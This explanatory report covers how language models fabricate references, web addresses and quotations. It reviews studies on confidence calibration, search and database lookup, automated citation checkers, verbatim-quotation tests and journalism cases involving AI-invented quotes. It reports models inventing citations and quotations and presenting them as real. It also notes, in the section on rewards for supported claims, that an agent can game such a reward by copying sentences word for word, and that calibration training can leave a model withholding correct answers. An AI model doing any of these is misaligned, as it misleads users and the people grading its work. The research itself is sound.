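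Other tests of stated confidence are no more encouraging. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that in four families of models, a correct answer got a higher stated confidence than a fabrication only 28% to 36% of the time, so higher confidence tended to accompany fabrication. But models' internal signals can be more accurate than the confidence they state. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence was off by 16 to 27 points, while an adjusted measure based on the models' own probabilities was off by 3 to 11. Calibration training could in principle close that gap, although earlier experiments found that which internal signals reveal an error depends on its cause.

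### Whole references or single fields

A model can't be more confident in a whole reference than in its least certain part. If it is 95% sure of the title of Tebb's article from the library letter, 90% sure of the author, 80% sure of the year and 2% sure of the starting page, it can be at most 2% sure that the whole reference is right. Under a rule that requires 75% confidence in the whole reference, the model would withhold all of it, although the title and author are enough for the user to find the article.

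A model that estimated its confidence in each field of a reference could give the title, author and year and leave the page number blank if unsure of it. This would also help with the invented co-authors that Topaz and colleagues found, because the model could write "Tebb and others" and readers could still find the paper.

Giving a separate confidence for each field of a reference can mislead if the work doesn't exist. A model may be 40% sure that an article exists and 90% sure that, if it does, it appeared in a certain journal. The probability that the journal is right is then only 36%. The model should therefore first state its confidence that the work exists, and readers should treat the other figures as conditional on that.

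Training a model to do this seems feasible. Wu and colleagues tried to attach confidence to single steps of maths solutions, but they had no labels for the steps, so the model had to learn from the final result. The improvement was much smaller than for whole answers (0.183 against 0.806 on their logarithmic scale). References don't have this problem, because a program can check every field against a catalogue. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) already labels author, title, year, venue and DOI separately, and a developer could use each label to compute a separate Brier reward. None of the calibration studies described here tried this.

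### The cost of declining

How many correct answers a model loses by declining depends on how well it chooses when to decline. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of all requests for references, with no sign that it was picking the ones it would have gotten wrong, whereas the model that Wei and colleagues trained lost few correct answers. Calibration training can also make a model too cautious. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on CommonsenseQA, an easy test on which the models were right about 91% of the time. The Brier reward raised calibration error there from 9 points to 30 because the model gave low confidence to correct answers. Such a model might withhold references to famous papers that it could have given correctly.

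Stating a confidence level avoids some of this loss, since the user still sees the reference and can decide whether to check it. This works only if users read the number and act on it, and many researchers already copy references without checking them.

Access to search is a good and often-cited reason to train models to recognise doubt. The model can give the references it is sure of and look up the rest, so declining to answer from memory causes only a short delay. However, the model searches only if it doubts a reference, so it won't check a fabrication it is confident in. If the search finds nothing, the usual grading still rewards a guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. And according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a model may still corrupt a record it has fetched from a database.

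A simpler option for references is to look up each title in an index. This takes a program one query per title, so a system with access to an index could check every reference, however confident the model is. Calibration then matters most when the model works offline, when no index covers the work, or when the doubt is about whether a source supports a claim.

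## Search and database lookup

A search tool lets a model correctly cite papers it did not memorize in training, because retrieval puts the record of a real paper into the prompt. This addresses gaps in what the model memorized more directly than any kind of reasoning training does. Commercial models with search still invent sources, however, because citing a source takes several steps and search helps with only some of them.

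### The steps from question to citation

Suppose the assistant that wrote the library letter can search and needs a source on the effects of Sunday opening. It has to decide to search, write a query, choose one of the results, copy that paper's details into a reference, and attach the reference to a claim.

| Step | What can go wrong | What would prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide to search | The model writes a reference from memory, and the work may not exist | A rule that every reference needs a lookup |
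| Write a query | The search misses the right paper | Better queries or a more complete index |
| Choose a record | The model picks the wrong paper | Reading the candidates more carefully |
| Copy the details | The model changes the authors, pages or web address | Software that copies the record |
| Attach it to a claim | The paper doesn't support the claim | Comparing the claim with the paper's text |

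Most chatbots can choose whether to search, and they write the reference as ordinary text either way. A model with search results in its prompt will often copy from them, but nothing stops it from filling in a field of the reference from its weights. This may be why search alone did not reduce fabrication in the small test by Campbell and colleagues.

A stricter system lets the model output only the number of a record it has fetched, and software then prints the title, authors and pages from the database. The model can't fabricate or distort a reference this way, although the database may contain errors. The model can still pick the wrong paper or cite one for a claim it doesn't support.

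### Invented and dead web addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten commercial systems that can search but write their own citations. A program tried to open every web address in the systems' answers to 100 research questions. When an address failed, the program looked for it in the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages. If there was an old copy, the address counted as dead, since the page had once existed; otherwise it counted as invented.

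Two of the ten were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Addresses | Invented | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
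| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Google's research agent | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Dead addresses, which used to work but no longer do, are a sign that a system really did search. A search index can still list a page that has gone offline, whereas a model that makes up an address will rarely produce one that used to work. About 110 addresses from the four OpenAI models with ordinary search failed, but none had an old copy, so none counted as dead. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote addresses without copying them from search results, though they couldn't see inside the systems to check.

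Google's agent gave about 113 web addresses per report and invented about 15 of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a much smaller share when using ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that the agent blends parts of addresses from the pages it has read. They report that Google's and OpenAI's agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight other systems. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary search models, so the difference reflects Google's agent more than research agents in general.

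Some of these rates may be too high because a real page that nobody archived counts as invented. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that performs the same check, so the models could replace bad addresses before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of failing addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5.1 figure is doubtful, because Rao and colleagues also class 1.8% of its final addresses as invented, which shouldn't be possible if only 0.6% failed. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of each model's addresses, mostly because websites block automated visitors.

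Part of the gain may come from citing less. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 addresses per question in a larger test without the tool, and 11 with it. Gemini's average hardly changed (10.7 without the tool and 9.7 with it), so its improvement is more convincing.

GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still failed. Using a lookup well evidently takes some general ability, so better reasoning could reduce fabrication by helping a model act on what it finds, even if it does little to improve recall.

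### Copying a record

In Rao and Callison-Burch's BibTeX test, the three models had each paper's title and first author and only had to find and copy its record. They searched in 97.4% of cases, so failure to search was rarely the problem.

Even so, the models did much better on famous papers. They got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for papers with few citations, and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which came out after the models' training data ended. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93.2% for famous papers to 41.4% for recent ones. If the models had just copied records, a paper's fame should have mattered much less. Some of the drop may come from indexes that had not yet added the newest papers, but GPT-5 consulted a median of more than 60 sources per paper for the harder papers and still got many details wrong.

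Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of fields right for recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cause of the gap is unclear because the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a field from a page or filled it in from memory.

Across all the papers, 10.1% of fields were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were made up and 1.0% belonged to another paper or version. Most of the errors were therefore omissions, which do far less harm than false details such as a wrong page number.

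To correct these entries, Rao and Callison-Burch built a program that doesn't use a language model. It takes a DOI, web address or title and fetches the paper's record from bibliographic databases. They tried two ways of combining the program with the models.

| | Fields right before | Fields right after | Right fields made wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model calls the program while it searches (GPT-5 and Claude) | 80.9% | 85.3% | 4.8% |
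| Model revises its finished entry against a fetched record (all three) | 83.6% | 91.5% | 0.8% |

The second method also raised the share of entries with no errors from 50.9% to 78.3%. But the program fetched each record using an address or DOI the researchers already had, so the models didn't have to find the paper. The researchers had also used the same program to build part of their answer key, so the fetched records were likely to match it. The result shows that models can mostly copy a correct record when given one. Software could copy the record without a model and without introducing new mistakes.

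The first method is closer to ordinary use because the models had to find the identifier themselves. Accuracy on recent papers rose only from 55.8% to 60.4%. The program corrected 49.2% of missing fields but only 14.9% of fields that belonged to another paper. If a model looks up the wrong paper, the program returns an accurate record of that paper.

### Choosing among real papers

*ATTRICITE* uses the stricter kind of system, which removes copying errors. The model reads a passage from a computer science paper with one citation removed, then has five actions to search Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, and select one of the papers it finds. It can't cite an invented paper because it can select only from the index. The test counts how often it selects the paper that the original author cited.

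On 299 passages from papers published in 2025, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the right paper 49.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 59.8% after reinforcement learning on 350 other passages, with a reward of 1 for the right paper and 0 otherwise. Without this training, GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7% and Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0%. Searching for the first eight significant words of the passage and taking the top result would have been right 35.5% of the time.

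This is an outcome reward, like those developers use for mathematics, but the model can't earn it by inventing something plausible. Goyal similarly rewarded real references, but the model wrote them from memory, and most of the references it produced were still false after training.

The remaining errors have two main sources, since

accuracy = share of passages where the search finds the paper × share of those where the model selects it

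If a search finds the right paper for 80% of passages and the model then selects it 75% of the time, accuracy is 60%. More searching can raise only the first rate. To raise the second, the model has to read the candidates and judge which one fits the passage, which is closer to reasoning than to recall. A model can also fail to select any paper, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when 154 of its 299 attempts ended in an error, which explains much of why its accuracy was only 32.8%.

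The test accepts only the paper that the original author cited, which is strict because several papers may support the same sentence. But the researchers kept only passages for which some query made from the passage's own words could find the paper. This makes the test lenient, since many real claims would be harder to trace.

### Separate rewards for existence and support

A reward can also cover the last step, attaching a source to a claim. *DR Tulu* describes an open research agent with eight billion weights, trained partly with the reward

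R = 0.6 × S + 0.4 × E

where E is the share of cited identifiers that match a passage the agent has actually retrieved, and S measures how well the cited passages support the claims. To compute S, another model gives each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and separately marks whether the passage is relevant (1 or 0). The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero if either is zero. S is the average over all claims. A claim that needs a citation but has none scores zero.

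Suppose the agent retrieves Tebb's article on library visits and cites it for the claim that Sunday opening raises school grades. The identifier is real, so E is 1, but the article doesn't support the claim, so S is 0 and the reward is 0.4. If the agent invents an identifier, E and S are both 0, and so is the reward. If it cites the article for a claim the article supports, the reward is 1. The reward therefore favors real sources over invented ones, and favors real sources most when they support the claim.

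An agent can exploit even a reward for supporting its claims by copying sentences word for word from its sources, since a copied sentence always has support. The researchers' main reward uses a list of criteria that changes during training, partly to penalise tricks like this.

It isn't clear that the citation reward made much difference. The researchers continued one training run both with and without it, and performance was about the same. The main run used it only for the first 650 steps. The agent's score on a test of scientific questions, which includes the quality of citations, rose from 72.3 before reinforcement learning to 88.3 after it, but the changing criteria probably account for most of the gain.

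### Right answers with the wrong sources

A user may assume that if an answer is correct and its link works, the linked page supports the answer. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for medical answers with a system called SourceCheckup. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the system, which generates medical questions, collects a model's answers with their web sources, and splits each answer into single statements. It then downloads the sources, and another model judges whether they support each statement.

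Valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even for models that retrieved documents, according to a summary of the results in *When fluency outpaces provenance*. Full support is a demanding standard for a long answer. If each of ten statements has a 95% chance of being supported, and the chances are independent, all ten will be supported only about 60% of the time. But in medicine, a single unsupported statement about a dose can matter more than nine supported ones. A source can also support a statement but be unsuitable, for example because it is out of date or describes a different group of patients.

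*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the last step almost in isolation by giving models the documents. It asked 20 models to answer 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files, which averaged 41 pages, and to mark the part of the page that contained the evidence. The table gives the average answer grade, out of 100, and the share of questions for which both the answer and the evidence were good enough.

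| Model | Answer grade | Right answer with right evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The two columns use different scales, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give an error rate. Still, the first three models have nearly the same answer grade but score between 17.5% and 76.0% for answer and evidence together, so answering correctly and citing correctly are separate abilities.

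Ma and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Only 1% to 5% came from a box drawn slightly in the wrong place, while 35% to 52%, depending on the model, were right answers that pointed to the wrong page or the wrong item on the page. In most cases, the models didn't already know the answers, because the researchers had removed questions that a large model could answer without the documents. A model may use the right passage to compute its answer and then generate a citation that doesn't reflect where the answer came from.

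### Checking citations after writing

A separate program can check citations after a model or a person writes them. Courts particularly need such checks. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

Waiting for better models may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the case citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The models differ in too many ways to tell what caused the rise.

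To test automatic checking, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 language-model summaries of court decisions, and most of these summaries were wrong. They tested the checkers on 390 of the 1,300 texts. One checker was an agent built on GPT-5 that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, for up to 30 steps per text. Another was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of each kind of error that the checkers caught.

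| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation has altered words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The researchers' earlier blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave lower figures for the GPT-5 agent on quotations (82.6%) and page numbers (18.2%), and a similar one for unsupported claims (84.0%). In both versions, the agent caught every nonexistent case.

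Whether a case exists is the easiest thing to check because it takes one query with a yes-or-no answer, and the database only has to list the case. Checking a quotation, or whether the case supports a claim, requires the text of the decision. Wrong page numbers are simple errors, but free databases often lack the official page numbers needed to catch them. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so a better model couldn't fully check those citations without better access.

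The score for nonexistent cases was perfect partly because the researchers cited series of court reports that don't exist, which are easier to spot than an invented case in a real series. The cases with mismatched names are a harder test because their references are real but lead to a different case, as many fabricated citations do. The GPT-5 agent caught all of those too.

The agent also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. One reason is that a missing record doesn't prove that a case is fake. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener search didn't find. The GPT-5 agent flagged 25.0% of them, and one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. A set of mostly honest briefs would contain fewer real errors, so an even larger share of the flags would be false. Someone would have to check each flag, though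 that is still less work than checking every citation.

Such a check can reduce fabricated references whatever their cause and requires no change to the model that wrote them. But deleting a false citation leaves a gap, as abstention does. To fill it, the system has to search for a real source and repeat all the earlier steps.

### Whether retrieval reduces reasoning errors

Search is unlikely to correct a faulty deduction. If a model divides £40,000 by 8,000 library visits and gets £50 instead of £5, documents about libraries won't correct the arithmetic. Search could help indirectly by finding a worked example or a calculator, but most tests of retrieval don't separate this from supplying a missing fact.

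Results in *DR Tulu* show how hard it is to tell whether search improves a model's reasoning or only supplies missing facts. Before the paper's special training, Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval correctly answered 18.9% of questions on 2Wiki, which require combining several facts. With the paper's search tools, which let it search repeatedly, it answered 44.0%. Its score on the single-fact questions of SimpleQA also rose, from 52.6% to 70.5%, so it may have improved on 2Wiki just because it found more of the facts it needed.

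An experiment by Ma and colleagues comes closer to a test. They gave four open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only the pages that contained the evidence instead of the whole document, and answer grades rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points. For questions that came with several documents, giving the models only the relevant one raised grades by 5.0 to 13.4 points. The longer prompts already contained the necessary facts, so the errors that disappeared count as reasoning errors by the definition used here, though many were probably failures to find the right passage rather than faulty inferences.

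This is the best evidence here for transfer from retrieval to reasoning, but it has weaknesses. The researchers picked the pages from their answer key, while a real search would sometimes miss the right page. They also adjusted the sharpness of the page images to how much each model could take in, so models given fewer pages may have seen clearer images. And if removing irrelevant pages helps, a search that adds irrelevant pages could make reasoning worse. A cleaner test would use problems that already state every necessary fact and compare the same model's answers with search on and off.

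## Fabricated quotations

A model can find the right article, cite it correctly and still misquote it. A reference only has to identify a work, so readers can often find the source despite a wrong page number or a missing co-author. A quotation has to reproduce someone's exact words, so even an accurate paraphrase is false if it is presented in quotation marks.

### Accurate meaning, false wording

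For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The answer included a quotation from Sharon Graham, general secretary of the union Unite, and cited a BBC article. The full report gives both Perplexity's version of the quotation and the article's, which differ in almost every phrase.

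| Graham's words in the article | Perplexity's quotation |
| --- | --- |
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

Perplexity's version keeps Graham's main point and the exact sum, £8,000, so a checker that tests only whether the article supports the sentence could pass it. Fixes for reasoning errors have the same weakness because they target steps that don't follow from the facts, and this error involves no such step. To catch it, software has to search the article for the exact words of the quotation.

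People can accept the meaning of a quotation and still deny having said it. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* quotes Lee McIntyre, a research fellow at Boston University, on efforts to undermine truth. According to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the first part of the quotation is accurate, but McIntyre didn't recall using the phrase "societal value" from the rest. He called the ideas "concordant with my work" and thought the sentence would be fine without quotation marks.

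A checker has to confirm who said a quotation as well as whether the words appear in the source. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the source it cited correctly attributed those words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister. Searching that source for the phrase would find it but wouldn't reveal the error.

In other cases, comparing meanings would be enough to catch the error. The European Parliament said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet", which is a different claim.

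### Quoting from memory

A model with no document to copy from has to produce a quotation from its weights. The limits on recalling rare facts apply to quotations too, and errors compound across the words of a sentence as they do across the fields of a reference.

Suppose Tebb really had written the twelve-word sentence in the library letter, "a library shut on Sunday is shut to anyone with a job". A model that knows Tebb's argument but not the wording can't work out by reasoning whether Tebb wrote "shut" or "closed". If it had a 50% chance of getting each word right, it would produce the whole sentence about once in 4,096 attempts. Even with a 95% chance for each word, it would get the sentence exactly right only 54% of the time.

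Exact recall should therefore depend on how often the training text repeats a sentence. The evidence is better for references than for quotations, since GPT-4.1 reproduces the details of highly cited papers almost word for word. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) contrasts this with earlier research, in which models reproduced memorized text only when the prompt supplied enough context. The need for context may matter for quotations, because someone who asks for one seldom supplies the sentence before it. A model may recall a famous line without that context but need it for a line from the middle of Tebb's article.

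Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models' memory for quotations in the opposite direction, by giving 11 models thousands of quotations of five to 30 words and asking for the author of each. On a set of 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people, GPT-5.1 named the right author 26.7% of the time. It gave no name for about 13%, so it named the wrong person for about 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well, and at least six of the other models were right less than 10% of the time.

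The models did better with more famous authors, whose names appear more often online, but fame and repetition don't fully explain the results. Berman and colleagues matched authors from different groups by fame, and the two best models still named White men correctly about ten percentage points more often than any other group. For part of the set, the researchers also counted search results that contained both the full quotation and the author's name. The median counts were similar across groups, at roughly 30 to 36. Search counts are rough, but they suggest that models often can't name the author of a quotation that appears on dozens of web pages.

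When the prompt included the quotation with its author's name, along with four similar quotations, accuracy was nearly perfect. This doesn't show whether models can find the author by themselves, because the researchers always included the right answer.

Naming an author also takes much less information than reproducing a sentence, so models may be even worse at quoting exactly than at attributing quotations. But nobody seems to have tested both tasks on the same quotations, and a model might recall a speech from its title more easily than it identifies the speech from one line.

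Better reasoning could help with attribution, but the test can't show whether it does, because Berman and colleagues turned reasoning off in every model that allowed it and used the lowest setting for the one that didn't. They point out that a model can sometimes guess the author from the kind of thing that person would say. The same ability is risky when a user asks for a quotation, because it can make a fabricated one more convincing.

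Understanding a quotation and identifying its source may both depend on context. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) reports that models of all sizes did poorly at explaining quotations and identifying their authors or sources from the words alone. Background information helped so much that Qwen3-8B, a small model, matched GPT-4o.

*QUILL* (2024) describes a method for checking the quotations that models produce. The method looks up each quotation in a database and separately checks that it matches any author or source named in the text. It suits famous sayings, but could count a genuine remark as invented if the remark isn't in the database.

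No published study appears to compare how often the same model invents quotations with reasoning on and off. Researchers could test this fairly easily using books and speeches whose full text is available. They could ask the model for a quotation from each, search for it in the text, and count exact, altered, invented and declined answers at each reasoning setting. They would also need to record how famous each quotation is. Otherwise, a model could seem to recall quotations better just because it had switched to famous ones, as GPT-5.5 may have done with references.

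Training can target the wording directly. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes training models to prefer answers that quote more from text they have already learned. Models from several developers then quoted more from Wikipedia and gave more truthful answers. The paper attributes the better answers partly to the quality of Wikipedia's text. This suggests that a fix for wording can also reduce factual errors. But a model can reuse phrases from Wikipedia and still attribute the wrong words to someone, so the result doesn't show that the models would invent fewer quotations from named people.

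### Copying from a supplied text

Small models make mistakes in quoting even when the prompt contains the text and they only have to copy it, so missing knowledge shouldn't be the cause. *SEER* (2025) tests whether models can copy out the words in a transcript that show emotion. It found that 16.3% of the passages Phi-4-mini returned did not appear in the transcript, even when differences in punctuation and capital letters were ignored. The figure was 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.2 3B.

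Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference to these rates. This is the closest available evidence on whether reasoning prevents invented quotations, but it is indirect because it comes from prompts that request reasoning rather than from models trained to reason, and because the models didn't have to recall anything.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer models on four American medical guidelines about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions based on the guidelines, such as how to classify a particular patient's blood pressure. Another model picked the relevant sections for each question, and all fourteen tested models received the same sections. Their instructions were to answer in two or three sentences and to attach a short passage, copied word for word, to every claim.

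The researchers checked each claim in three steps. Software looked for a quotation attached to the claim, then searched for the quoted words in the section the model had cited. A language model then judged whether the quotations found there supported all, some or none of the claim.

The search for the words is a string match, which compares characters and ignores meaning. It allows differences in capitalization, spacing, dashes, and the shape of quotation marks. Before comparing, it removes the guideline's reference numbers, bullets, and table formatting. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the pieces around it must appear in the section in the same order. The match skips pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two pieces must remain.

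A misleading quotation can pass these rules. If Tebb's article said "Sunday opening raised the number of visits but did not affect school grades," the quotation "Sunday opening raised … school grades" would match, even though it contradicts the finding. The model that judged support might also miss this, because it received the question, the claim and the quotations but not the original section. Such quotations probably had little effect on the results, since the ellipsis rule accounted for at most 2.1% of quotations from any model except GPT-4.1 mini (7.3%).

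The failure rate includes invented quotations, altered quotations, and real quotations for which the model cites the wrong section, because all three fail the match.

For five of the fourteen models, the table shows the share of claims that remained after each check. The last column adds claims for which the researchers later found the missing evidence in the same guideline sections.

| Model | Has a quotation | Quotation is verbatim | Full support | Full support after a further search |
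| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never got the wording of a quotation wrong, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. Most of the other claims were partly supported. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the twelfth week.

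Opus 5 seems mostly to have chosen too little evidence for claims that it had good grounds to make. Zhang and colleagues took 345 claims from Opus 5 that went beyond their quotations and had a language model look for the missing details in the sections Opus 5 had received. The language model found a passage for 316 of them. Together with the 244 claims that already had full support, this brings the number of supported claims to 560 of 658, or 85.1%. This figure may be slightly high, because the researchers checked the wording of the new passages but describe no second check of whether they supported the claims.

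Part of the reason is that Opus 5 wrote long sentences, which contain more details to support. But even among claims of under 25 words, its quotations gave full support 59.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4. (These figures leave out claims without a verbatim quotation.)

The instructions also affected how well quotations supported claims. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage that supported every point of a claim, rather than a short passage, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 54.0%. Some of that rise could be chance, since the model scored 43.4% and 43.2% when the researchers repeated the original test. Across all fourteen models, the new instruction raised the support rate for claims with a verbatim quotation by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

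The new instruction reduced the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with verbatim quotations from 36.3% to 21.1%. It attached fewer quotations overall, and a smaller share of its claims with quotations had a verbatim one. The tested models generally quoted longer passages under the new instruction, which gives a model that copies poorly more chances to make a mistake.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often got the wording of quotations wrong, even under the original instruction. Of its 783 quotations, 31% failed the string match, 44.8% were exact copies, and 23.9% passed only because the match ignores formatting. Haiku 4.5 also gave no quotation for about a quarter of its claims. A further search raised its share of fully supported claims only to 38.6%, mainly because the researchers ran it only on claims that a verbatim quotation already partly supported.

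These two Claude models need different fixes. For Haiku 4.5, software could print the exact passage, as it can print a reference from a database record. Zhang and colleagues mention LongCite, an earlier system in which a model gives the numbers of the sentences that support its claim. For Opus 5, printing the passage would change almost nothing, because the model needs to check each detail of a claim against its quotation. Better reasoning might help it do that.

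We don't know whether reasoning makes copying more accurate, because the researchers used high reasoning effort wherever a model offered it and didn't compare the results with reasoning off. Access to reasoning didn't guarantee accurate copying, since Haiku 4.5 had a large reasoning allowance and still made errors.

The test also favored the models because the researchers built the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were almost always in the supplied text. They point out that models could do worse when the evidence is missing. A model might then invent a supporting quotation, an error this test was unlikely to prompt.

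The results depend somewhat on the judge. Two human annotators, both members of the research team, agreed with the main judge on 91.4% and 88.6% of 70 cases. Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, rated 29.6% of the Opus 5 claims with a verbatim quotation as fully supported, compared with 37.8% for the main judge. The string match avoids this problem because it gives the same result every time.

### Misquotations in a book and in the news

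Invented quotations can get past professional writers and editors. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that 26 quotations in his book didn't hold up, although it had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing.

There were several kinds of error. The technology journalist Kara Swisher told The New York Times that she had never said the words attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations didn't appear in her book and misrepresented her views, so someone who knew her work might have spotted them from the meaning alone. Meredith Broussard had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. A search of that book would have shown that the words were missing, but not that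 she had said them elsewhere.

By his own account, Peter Vandermeersch, a senior journalist at the European publisher Mediahuis, lost track of the wording in a different way. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) describes an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, which alleged that dozens of fabricated quotations appeared in 15 of his 53 articles. Vandermeersch said he had summarized reports with AI tools, worked from the summaries, and presented as quotations what should have been paraphrases. An accurate summary can contain none of the original words, so putting quotation marks around it creates a false quotation.

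That explanation may not cover every case. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one person he misquoted replies that the words couldn't have been a paraphrase because there was no original statement. CJR also reports that he quoted eight people from a project in which none of them appeared.

Quotations extracted by an AI tool need checking even when the tool was asked for exact words. Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, was writing about a software engineer's blog post. In a statement published by Aftermath, Edwards says he tried an AI tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material" while he was ill. The published article contained fabricated quotations. Ars Technica took it down after two days and later fired him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Searching the blog post for each quotation before publication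 would have exposed the fabrications.

These cases don't show how often models invent quotations. They became public because someone noticed the errors, and nobody has counted how many AI-supplied quotations other writers published correctly or removed before publication. Vandermeersch's share of affected articles, 15 of 53, also depends on how often he used AI and how carefully he checked its output, so it can't be treated as a model's error rate.

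The causes are also uncertain. The writers describe their methods from memory, and the reports don't include the full prompts and answers that would show whether a model invented the words or a person put quotation marks around a paraphrase. The reports also omit the reasoning settings, so we can't tell from these cases whether more reasoning would have prevented the errors.

The study by the EBU and BBC comes closer to measuring how often assistants fabricate quotations. Of 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, ranging from 4% for Microsoft's Copilot to 20% for Google's Gemini. These percentages are shares of answers, not quotations, and they combine invented words, altered words and wrong speakers. The study tested free versions of the assistants from May and June 2025, so newer ones may do better.

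It can be hard to tell how a false quotation arose, even with the sources available. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. The evaluator suspected that ChatGPT had picked up the mistake from those reports. If so, the model presented a journalist's summary as Trudeau's own words, and checking whether the sentence fairly represented his views wouldn't have caught the error.
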